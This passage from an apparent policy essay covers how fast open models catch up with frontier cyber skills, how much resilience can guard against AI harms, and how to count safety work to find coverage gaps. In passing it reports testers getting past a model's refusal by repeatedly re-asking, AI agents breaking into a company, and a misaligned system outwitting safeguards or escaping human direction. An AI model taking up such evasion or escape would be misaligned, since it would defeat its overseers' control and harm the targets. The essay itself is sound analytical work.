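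The UK's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills more directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier. The institute also ran longer tests in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In those networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

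AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI says the result can't be used to predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026.

Open models can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports the same of Kimi K3, a later open model that the British and American institutes tested together. Both findings are consistent with a lag of a few months if the frontier advanced a long way in that time. The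 lag may also be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two, though its data are imperfect.

Attacks also become cheaper when the buffer ends. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, on tasks that both models solved every time. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. Defenders should therefore expect more attacks after the buffer, not just the same number from different people.

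### How long defenders need

The table compares these lags with the time that various repairs and reforms have taken.

| What takes time | How long |
|---|---|
| Open models matching the frontier in general ability | 4 months on average, according to Epoch AI |
| Open models matching the frontier in cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, according to AISI; 6 to 7, according to Epoch AI |
| Organisations fully fixing a flaw that attackers already exploit | 43 days (median, 2025) |
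| Open-source maintainers fixing flaws that Anthropic reported in May 2026 | Under 40% fixed after more than five months |
| Factories turning electricity into higher productivity | Nearly 40 years |

The 43-day median comes from a yearly Verizon report covered by SecurityWeek. It is well within every estimate of the buffer, but it presumably describes only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, and they fully fixed only 26% of those on the American government's list of flaws under attack. Both figures had worsened from 32 days and 38% a year earlier, while the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. Defenders were therefore already slowing down before AISI found, in tests of open models released in 2026, that the cyber buffer had shrunk.

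Tests also show how well AI can turn a published fix into an attack. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, without help, built eight working attacks from 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser and eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Open models can now do some of this. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers.

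Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. If a cheap model can work out the flaw from the fix itself, this secrecy protects them for less time, perhaps a few days.

Institutions move even more slowly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of smoking, where measures took decades to follow the evidence, which is discouraging when the buffer is four to seven months. But many defences don't have to wait for a new law or a change in public attitudes; a hospital, for example, can test its backups this month.

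### Four positions on how far to rely on the layer

Bernardi and colleagues hold the most cautious position, that adaptation should complement capability-modifying interventions. The arithmetic supports them. The layers' chances of failure multiply, so even a mediocre safeguard is worth having if it fails for different reasons than the others. Their position is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how much money each side should get. A government could spend 1% or 60% of its AI safety budget on adaptation and claim to be following it. They add that adaptation will succeed only if society puts responses into practice as fast as AI creates new problems. They warn that society may not be equipped to do this, and the buffer figures also put it in doubt.

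Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want resilience to be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They use "normal" to mean that AI remains a tool people control and that its effects take decades to arrive, which gives institutions time to adjust. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

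Their evidence is about adoption. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

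These examples suggest that careful institutions adopt AI slowly. A hospital waits for proof because a mistake could kill a patient, whereas a fraudster whose tool fails nine times out of ten can still make money from the tenth attempt. In The Next Web's story *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The limits on speed that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may therefore hold back defenders more than attackers, which would undermine a strategy based mainly on resilience. However, criminals also have to organise themselves, and a model that succeeds in a simulated network without defenders may do worse in a real one.

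Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. This is a strong argument against an indefinite ban on spreading a capability, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months, which is much less burdensome.

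Toner defends such delays. She agrees with advocates of strict nonproliferation that AI could help terrorists cause mass casualties and that society isn't ready. But she disagrees with the strategy of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to deny terrorists dangerous models indefinitely by tracking chips, protecting weights and adding safeguards. She thinks these tools are useful for delaying access, and that governments should use the extra time to work on disease monitoring, protective equipment, better security for infrastructure and plans for recovery.

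A hypothetical example shows how the available time affects protection. Suppose a programme protects 5% of a country's power companies each month, starting when a dangerous capability first appears, and that any attack on an unprotected company succeeds. With a four-month buffer, 20% of the companies are protected when the capability spreads. With seven months, 35% are protected, and if governments delay diffusion by a further six months, 65% are. If a dispute over who should pay delays the start of the programme by three months, a four-month buffer leaves time to protect only 5%.

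Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer, delaying a capability's spread and forecasting it earlier. An early forecast lets work begin before the buffer starts, rather than lengthening the buffer as defined above. In the example, three months' warning protects as many companies as three months' delay, without keeping the model from anyone who would use it well. But warning can't replace delay for every defence. A company can check its backups and list its equipment in advance, but it can't search its software with the model until the model exists.

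Toner accepts that, in some cases, defenders can protect themselves to some extent by using the newest model against attackers who have last year's. Some people think defenders can always rely on this and so need no such effort, but slow repairs limit the protection. Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source software months ago, and many are still there.

She names the conditions under which her position would fail, and they are the clearest of any position's. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Still, of the three positions that give the layer a large role, hers fits the evidence on misuse best, because it depends on a gap that researchers can measure and on work whose progress they can track.

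The fourth position is that no outer layer can protect people from a misaligned AI system far more capable than they are. The system's ability is the common cause of failure in both layers. An AI that can outwit its developer's safeguards can probably outwit a bank or a power company as well, so *g* approaches 100% and the outer layer adds almost no protection, as in the second row of the first table. Buterin concedes part of this in *d/acc*.

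This conclusion is reasonable for an extreme case, but it doesn't establish how capable a system must be to count as one. A system that is only somewhat better than human experts still needs money, machines or materials, and defenders can make each of these harder to get. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. The model was of some use against a leading lab's agents, but it didn't prevent the break-in, and a single case can't show how much difference it made.

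Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They disagree with the fourth position about whether such a system will ever exist, and trials of phishing lessons or patching can't settle that. They say they haven't tried to put probabilities on their predictions. Anyone choosing between the two positions has to estimate those probabilities themselves, because resilience is a good main strategy if no such system is built and a weak one if it is.

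### Misuse, sudden loss of control and gradual disempowerment

These positions conflict only in part, because they concern different harms. The case for the outermost layer is strongest for misuse, where the attackers are people with limited resources, capabilities usually appear at the frontier before criminals can get them, and societies have long experience with people misusing new tools. Toner bases her argument on that experience and says the argument doesn't extend to AI takeover, about which she feels "much less sanguine".

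Sudden loss of control means that an AI system quickly escapes human direction and pursues its own aims. Lack of experience is one problem, and the loss of the adaptation buffer is another. The buffer disappears because the dangerous system is already at the frontier, so it could cause harm from inside its developer before any outside defender has used anything similar. Most protection has to come from the developer or from rules about the frontier, which Toner thinks governments can enforce more easily than rules about fixed capabilities.

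The outermost layer still offers some protection against loss of control. Secure infrastructure could slow a system that is not overwhelmingly capable, and the delay might let people notice it and shut it down. Planning for that emergency is also a form of adaptation. But a map that shows a well-funded resilience layer shouldn't lead readers to think that the risk of losing control has been dealt with.

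Gradual disempowerment means people slowly lose influence as institutions hand decisions to AI, without any attack or escape. It is close to Bernardi and colleagues' example of automated decisions, which they say could go wrong in several ways. An AI that decides better than people on average may sometimes decide much worse, officials tend to defer to machines, and people may lose the skills they would need to take back the decisions.

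Here societies may have years to respond, so speed is less of a problem. But the outermost layer consists of courts, regulators, auditors and companies, the same institutions that would be handing over their decisions to AI. An antitrust-style agency can remove a harmful AI decision-maker only if its own staff can still judge the case without relying on similar AI. This is another common cause, and it acts too gradually for anyone to say exactly when the layer failed. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. A government could check which trend is under way by tracking how often officials overrule AI recommendations and whether they are right when they do.

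| Harm | Is there a buffer? | What could defeat the outer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Usually, a few months | Slow repairs, or defences that share the attackers' way in |
| Sudden loss of control | Probably not | The system's own ability |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps years | Institutions' dependence on the AI they are meant to check |

### Measuring a society's capacity

The calculation needs an estimate of how often the outer layer fails in a particular country. The closest thing to a method is in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Gandhi and colleagues. They adapt the indicators that other fields use to judge whether a community could withstand a flood or an epidemic, and sort them into three groups.

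Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity covers the resources for an immediate response, including emergency services, stocks of medicine and the rate at which organisations install patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as training security staff or requiring checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The groups overlap, since a weak health service is both a vulnerability and a lack of coping capacity.

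Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They identified opportunities to improve stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and government cybersecurity. But they gave the country no total score, and they couldn't say whether its resilience was adequate because they had no definition of an ideal state or comparable figures for other countries. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only whether a country does better than others.

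The data were also uneven. An international index of health security published its detailed scores, but Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with useful detail. Some proposed indicators are indirect. For example, one uses the number of people in a country on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals. Many programmers know little about security, so a country could score well on this indicator and still lack people who can respond to an attack.

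Developers could also use the results, for instance by making their models refuse more requests in countries with weak defences. They would then be choosing the inner safeguards according to the strength of the outer layer. People in poorer countries would get a more restricted product, and Gandhi and colleagues would probably want the affected communities to help decide this.

The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, which are forms of misuse. It does not yet cover loss of control, which was considered but left out because the definitions were not ready, or chronic overreliance on AI, which is listed for future work. These are the two harms that the outermost layer is least certain to help with.

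Even for misuse, a label such as "high readiness" can't go into the formula. A more useful indicator would be the share of exposed systems that defenders repair before open models catch up with the frontier. For one kind of cyberattack, a government could list the exposed systems when a frontier model first gains the capability, then count how many have been repaired when an open model matches it. The unrepaired share would be a rough estimate of the layer's failure rate, and repeating the count for each new capability would show whether the country was getting faster at repairs.

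## Counting the work and judging coverage gaps

Mapmakers usually look for coverage gaps by comparing counts of papers, projects or grants across the areas of a map. They rarely have an estimate of how often the outermost layer fails, from which a funder could judge how much protection is missing. Once a map includes that layer, the comparison depends heavily on where the mapmaker decides the layer ends.

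### One set of projects, three boundaries

Suppose a mapmaker has sorted 100 AI safety projects into 60 on developing models, 25 on evaluating them and 15 on monitoring them after release. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. The mapmaker now adds the outermost layer and has to choose a boundary for it:

- **Narrow:** only work whose authors call it AI safety. This adds 5 projects.
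- **Middle:** any work on harms specific to AI, such as a criminologist's study of fraud with cloned voices. This adds 25 projects, including the 5 above.
- **Wide:** all cyber defence, biosecurity and fraud prevention that would help against attackers who use AI. This adds 300 projects, including the 25 above.

| Area (invented figures) | No outermost layer | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
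| Development (60 projects) | 60% | 57% | 48% | 15% |
| Evaluation (25 projects) | 25% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Monitoring (15 projects) | 15% | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Outermost layer | – | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Total projects | 100 | 105 | 125 | 400 |

Development falls from 60% of the map to 57% with the narrow boundary, 48% with the middle one and 15% with the wide one, although no project has changed. Suppose a funder treats any area with less than 10% of the projects as neglected. No area is neglected on the original map or with the middle boundary. With the narrow boundary, the outermost layer is neglected, at 4.8%. With the wide boundary, evaluation and monitoring are neglected.

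Some comparisons don't depend on the boundary. Development has four times as many projects as monitoring in every column, because adding outside work shrinks the share of every inner area by the same factor. If the outermost layer adds *k* projects, an inner area with *n* projects has this share of the map:

share = *n* / (100 + *k*)

A funder choosing between development and monitoring can therefore ignore the argument about boundaries. That argument matters when someone compares an inner area with the outermost layer, or treats a small share of the work as proof of neglect.

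The narrow boundary measures how much attention people in AI safety give to societal resilience. The middle one measures how much research the harms of AI have prompted, whoever does it. The wide one comes closest to measuring how much work protects people, because a firewall stops malware whether or not its designers had AI safety in mind.

The wide boundary is also the hardest to apply. Cybersecurity alone is a huge field, so the 300 could easily become 3,000 if the mapmaker kept searching. Presenting a wide count as a minimum and saying when the search stopped is safer.

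The unit of counting matters as much as the boundary. Suppose an average development project costs $3 million, an evaluation or monitoring project $1 million, and a project in the outermost layer $200,000. With the middle boundary, the outermost layer has 20% of the projects but receives only $5 million of the $225 million total, or about 2%. Reporting either percentage alone would be misleading.

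### Counts of safety evaluations

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, counts how many safety evaluations look beyond the AI model itself. The count includes every relevant evaluation that the team and its reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 and that had been applied to a generative AI system.

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary by Weidinger and Isaac (2023), reports that 85.6% of the evaluations dealt with capability, or what a system produces. Another 9.1% dealt with human interaction, or how people use the system, and 5.3% with systemic impact, or its effects on institutions, the economy or the environment.

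Systemic-impact evaluations overlap with only one part of the outermost layer, ecosystem monitoring, so the 5.3% figure does not measure the layer's size. A bank's trial of its fraud checks would not appear in the count, because the bank is testing its own defences rather than an AI system. But the count does include studies of how much local water a data centre uses for cooling, which most people would not call a defence against AI. The figure is better evidence of how rarely researchers look for harm outside the model than of how well society is protected.

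The unit of counting also affects this result. A test that runs a model on a fixed list of questions counts as one evaluation, and so does a study that follows workers for several years. Systemic studies could therefore take up much more than 5.3% of researchers' time.

The collection method was weak because the group could include only work it had heard of. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, replaced it with a systematic search of academic databases and the websites of policy organisations. They also checked the documents that companies publish about their models, traced citations, and invited submissions from other researchers. The search covered work in English from January 2018 to 15 December 2023 and found more than 200 evaluations.

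Most of these evaluations again tested the model in isolation. Studies of human interaction and systemic impact were rare overall, though more common for harms to human autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harms. The agreement between the two counts suggests the search was sound, but it is weaker evidence that the boundary was drawn in the right place, because many of the same people worked on both counts and again included only evaluations of generative AI.

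Both groups also warned against treating the number of evaluations as a measure of coverage. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, such as stereotyping and abusive content. But 23% of them measured bias by testing whether a model associated men and women with particular jobs, while traits such as age, religion and disability received little attention. In the 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that the number of evaluations can't show that researchers have covered a risk, but finding none is a clear sign that nobody can yet evaluate it.

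Low shares may also reflect habits across computer science. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human AI Systems* cites a count in which about 9% of papers at two leading computer science conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved data from people. The match with the 9.1% above is probably a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things. Still, the count suggests that computer scientists seldom study people in any subfield, so more money for safety evaluation may not change the proportions unless some of it goes to social scientists.

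#### A newer count with a different scope

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent count, though it does not settle whether systemic evaluation has grown. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. It scores each one from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed account) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

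Part of that difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so those studies had something to report, but they counted a developer's report even if it never mentioned the subject.

The new figures exclude society-level evaluations, which cover matters such as trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people deploy a model. These evaluations are the closest to the outermost layer, so the new figures are not comparable with the 5.3%.

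The study helps explain why some gaps persist. Developers reported less about environmental impacts after the third quarter of 2023, although they had shown they could report them. One of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that companies often evaluate social impacts only when this helps a product, affects business measures or satisfies a regulator. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, and outsiders could not fill this gap because they depend on the developers for the facts. A disclosure rule might close it, but a grant to an independent laboratory would do little.

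### Company papers and expert priorities

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted safety papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024 for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, then put each of 80 relevant papers into the single category that fitted best.

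| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller areas together | 11 | 14% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Readers can't conclude anything from the outermost layer's absence from the table, because Delaney and colleagues excluded systemic AI safety, which they described as reducing risk through the contexts in which AI systems operate. They also excluded measures for fixing systems that companies have already released. They wanted to learn what companies publish about building safe models.

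Even within that scope, the two zeros have different meanings. Companies had published nothing on multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or on methods for controlling AIs that may not share their developers' aims. Delaney and colleagues thought multi-agent safety would progress slowly without outside support, but they were less worried about control. They had asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Where companies have such reasons, they may begin publishing. Google DeepMind endorsed control work the following year.

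This analysis of incentives is the most useful part of the method for anyone mapping the outermost layer. The count depends on what companies publish, and they have good reasons to keep some safety work private. It is also vulnerable to programming errors, which caused an earlier version to miss relevant papers.

The same institute later asked experts what researchers should work on. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers and received ratings from 53. It divided technical research into 105 topics, and each respondent rated only the topics in their own field.

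Respondents rated importance, on a scale of 1 to 5, by whether solving a topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. They rated tractability, on the same scale, by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

promise = importance × tractability

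Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second at 20.22, tests for deception and related behaviour third at 20.19, and monitoring of AI agents fourth at 19.70.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings are fragile and recommend treating the results as one piece of evidence among many. Three people rated the top topic's importance, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have dropped to third. Another 29 topics had too few ratings to be ranked.

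The survey can't be used to rank the outermost layer either, because O'Brien and colleagues kept to technical work on or around the model and intentionally left out governance and the study of how AI fits into society. Of the respondents who described their expertise, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, so they might not have been well qualified to judge topics such as hospital preparedness even if the survey had included them.

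The results still matter to people who work on resilience. O'Brien and colleagues interpret eight of the top ten topics as helping society avoid being caught unprepared by dangerous new abilities. But a test that finds such an ability is useful only if somebody prepares for it, and the survey did not ask whether anybody would. A funder who followed the ranking alone could fund good tests without funding any response to their findings.

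The tractability question would probably also have lowered the scores of much of the outermost layer. Access control and interface hardening, which protects AI systems from intruders, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Securing a country's water companies with $10 million in two years would be even harder. A low tractability score may mean that a problem needs a larger budget, not that work on it is a poor use of money.

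The paper count and the survey are more informative together than alone. Companies had published nothing on multi-agent safety, though experts put three multi-agent topics among the 15 most promising. Companies had published 31 papers on human feedback, but no topic of that kind was in the experts' top 15. This is reasonable evidence of a mismatch, within technical safety research, between what companies publish and what experts consider promising. Nobody has combined the two methods this way for the outermost layer.

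### Counts of mitigations

A third kind of count covers recommended measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents. It defined a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk from AI, which could include installing a backup generator at a hospital.

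Hardly any societal resilience measure fits the 23 subcategories in Saeri and colleagues' scheme. The scheme covers company boards, model security, staged release and documentation, but has no subcategory for checking DNA orders or training bank staff. The subcategories nearest to the outermost layer are incident reporting, incident response and recovery, and ways for users to seek redress. Saeri and colleagues describe these mainly as things that organisations do about their own AI systems.

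The definition is broad enough, so the omission comes from the choice of documents, most of which advise people who develop, deploy or regulate AI. Of the 831 mitigations, 815 (98%) fitted the scheme. This percentage shows how well the scheme fits these documents, not the share of mitigations that fall to developers.

The count also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. A profile of generative AI risks from the American standards agency NIST supplied 203 mitigations and a British government document supplied 170, together making up 45% of the database. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report supplied 26, but it probably contained more than an eighth as much useful advice as the NIST profile.

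The results differed when the data came from news articles about AI incidents instead of official guidance. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) started from 9,705 such articles, used a structured set of instructions to extract the actions people took in response, and sorted those actions with an extended version of the MIT scheme. It found such actions in 6,893 of the articles.

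Popchanovska and colleagues assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629, or 40%, were for kinds of action missing from the original scheme. They added four categories, including legal and regulatory enforcement and financial and market controls, both of which organizations other than the developer can carry out.

News reports are biased toward failures because they appear after something has gone wrong. They contain many penalties and corrections but few of the precautions that prevent incidents. Because a famous case can produce dozens of articles, the number of labels also partly reflects press attention. Popchanovska and colleagues assigned about 3.5 labels per article, so the labels are not independent measures either.

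The comparison is still useful because written guidance suggests that mitigation is mostly the responsibility of AI organisations, while news reports show courts, regulators and markets doing much of it. Neither source covers the fraud investigators and hospital managers whose work is never reported as an AI story. To count that work, a mapmaker would have to search the records of the fields those people work in.

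### Following the money

Funding seems a better unit than papers because a dollar is worth the same in every area. However, funders choose their own categories, which rarely match a mapmaker's boundaries.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, funds outside research on the four risks in its resilience programme through its Challenge Fund. If AISI pays for a study of AI-assisted scams, the grant clearly belongs in the outermost layer under the narrow boundary. If a bank pays a university for the same study, the narrow boundary may exclude it, though the middle one would include it. Adding up only the budgets of AI safety funders would miss the bank's money.

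Funders of technical work have the same problem with labels. O'Brien and colleagues report that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy made $25 million of grants to test AI agents on realistic tasks. It also planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas, including experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Most maps would put both sums under evaluation or development. But the agent tests also help outsiders prepare, so a funder could reasonably describe part of the $25 million as spending on resilience.

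A large total can also hide how little each topic receives. If Open Philanthropy divided the $40 million equally, each area would get about $1.9 million, less than a fifth of the $10 million that the survey's respondents had in mind. Similarly, a country may budget billions for cybersecurity and spend almost nothing on a particular threat.

Funding announcements can be counted twice and can overstate what has been spent. Suppose a foundation promises $50 million over five years for "AI resilience" and gives $20 million of it to a government programme, which then makes grants. After the first year, projects have received $5 million. A mapmaker who adds the foundation's $50 million to the government's $20 million will record $70 million, but the total commitment is $50 million, an average of $10 million a year. The $5 million that projects have received is the right figure to compare with the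 money already spent on other areas.

Adaptation's 27% share of climate finance doesn't give mapmakers a stable funding target for the outermost layer, because the answer depends on what they count. If the inner areas receive $100 million, the outermost layer would need about $37 million to reach 27% of the total, but it has probably passed that share already if the mapmaker counts all relevant cyber defence. There is also no reason to think that 27% is the right share for climate adaptation.

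### Mistakes that create or hide gaps

A small share of the work doesn't necessarily mean an area is neglected, though assuming so is the most common mistake. The problem may need only a little work. In a hypothetical case, two teams might be enough to maintain a shared list of AI incidents, and a third would mostly duplicate their effort. An area can also have a large share and still need much more work, as the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms suggest.

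Double counting is harder to notice. In the invented map with the middle boundary, suppose 5 of the 15 monitoring projects also appear among the 25 in the outermost layer, so the total is 120 projects, not 125. If the mapmaker counts those 5 in both places, the shares add up to more than 100%. Delaney and colleagues avoided this by choosing one category for each paper. A mapmaker can also count a project that fits two areas as half in each. The outermost layer would then have 22.5 of 120 projects, or 19%, and monitoring would have 12.5, or 10%.

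Renaming an area can look like growth, as with ecosystem monitoring in the Singapore Consensus. Suppose the narrow boundary puts 5 projects in the outermost layer and 15 in monitoring. If the mapmaker then moves 10 monitoring projects to the outermost layer, that layer's share rises from 4.8% to 14.3%, and monitoring's falls from 14.3% to 4.8%.

Readers can mistake an excluded topic for one that nobody works on. A mapmaker can prevent this by marking excluded topics "not counted" instead of leaving them off or writing zero.

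### A procedure for judging a gap

To call something a gap is to claim that the work done falls short of the work needed, so a mapmaker has to state both amounts. The following steps make the claim possible to check:

1. State the unit, such as papers, full-time researchers or dollars spent in a given year.
2. State the boundary, including the search terms, the dates and the rule for work that fits two areas.
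3. State the required level of work and where it comes from. It could come from specialists, a list of tasks for a particular threat, or an outcome that a country wants to reach.
4. Compare the work done with the required level.
5. Repeat the comparison with at least one other boundary, and preferably with another unit.
6. Ask whether somebody already has a reason to fill the gap.

Claims of a coverage gap usually lack an estimate of how much work the area needs. None of the counts of evaluations, company papers or mitigations includes one, so they can't establish by themselves that an area has too little work. The exception is an area with no work at all where everyone agrees that some is necessary.

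For example, suppose the mapmaker asks specialists how many projects three topics in the outermost layer need. The figures are again invented. Under the wide boundary, another 88 projects cover biosecurity and other topics.

| Topic (invented figures) | Needed | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Is it a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | 50 | 1 | 6 | 160 | Not with the wide boundary |
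| Detecting AI-generated scams | 8 | 2 | 13 | 45 | Only with the narrow boundary |
| Notifying people whom AI agents have harmed | 10 | 2 | 6 | 7 | With every boundary |

Under the narrow boundary, all three topics look like gaps. A wider boundary removes two of them, because cybersecurity researchers and criminologists were already doing the work. Only notification stays below the required level under every boundary considered, so it is the safest to call a gap, and the mapmaker can do so without deciding which boundary is correct.

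A gap can reopen if AI increases the amount of work a field needs. If AI tools find flaws so quickly that specialists now want 200 repair projects instead of 50, the 160 existing ones are no longer enough. Even large, old fields can therefore have gaps, and a mapmaker should ask when the specialists made their estimate.

The unit of measurement needs the same scrutiny. For software repair, the share of flaws or exposed systems that defenders have fixed is a better measure than the number of projects. Few other parts of the layer have such measures, so most maps will have to count projects or money for now.

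The procedure also works on real data. Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on multi-agent safety from three companies over 31 months, so their unit and boundary are clear. With a wider boundary the count would not be zero, because they note that academics and civil society groups had begun to explore the subject. The count therefore supports the claim that leading companies were not publishing on multi-agent safety, but not the claim that nobody was working on it. The high ratings in the 2025 survey suggest that experts wanted more work on it, but they do not measure how much more.

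The last step is to apply the additionality test again, which matters most when a funder must choose between topics. A bank that covers its customers' fraud losses has a reason to pay for scam detection itself, so a grant for that work may only replace the bank's money. Few companies earn anything by telling people that an AI agent has read their medical files. If both topics were short by the same number of projects, a grant for notifying people would probably lead to more additional work.
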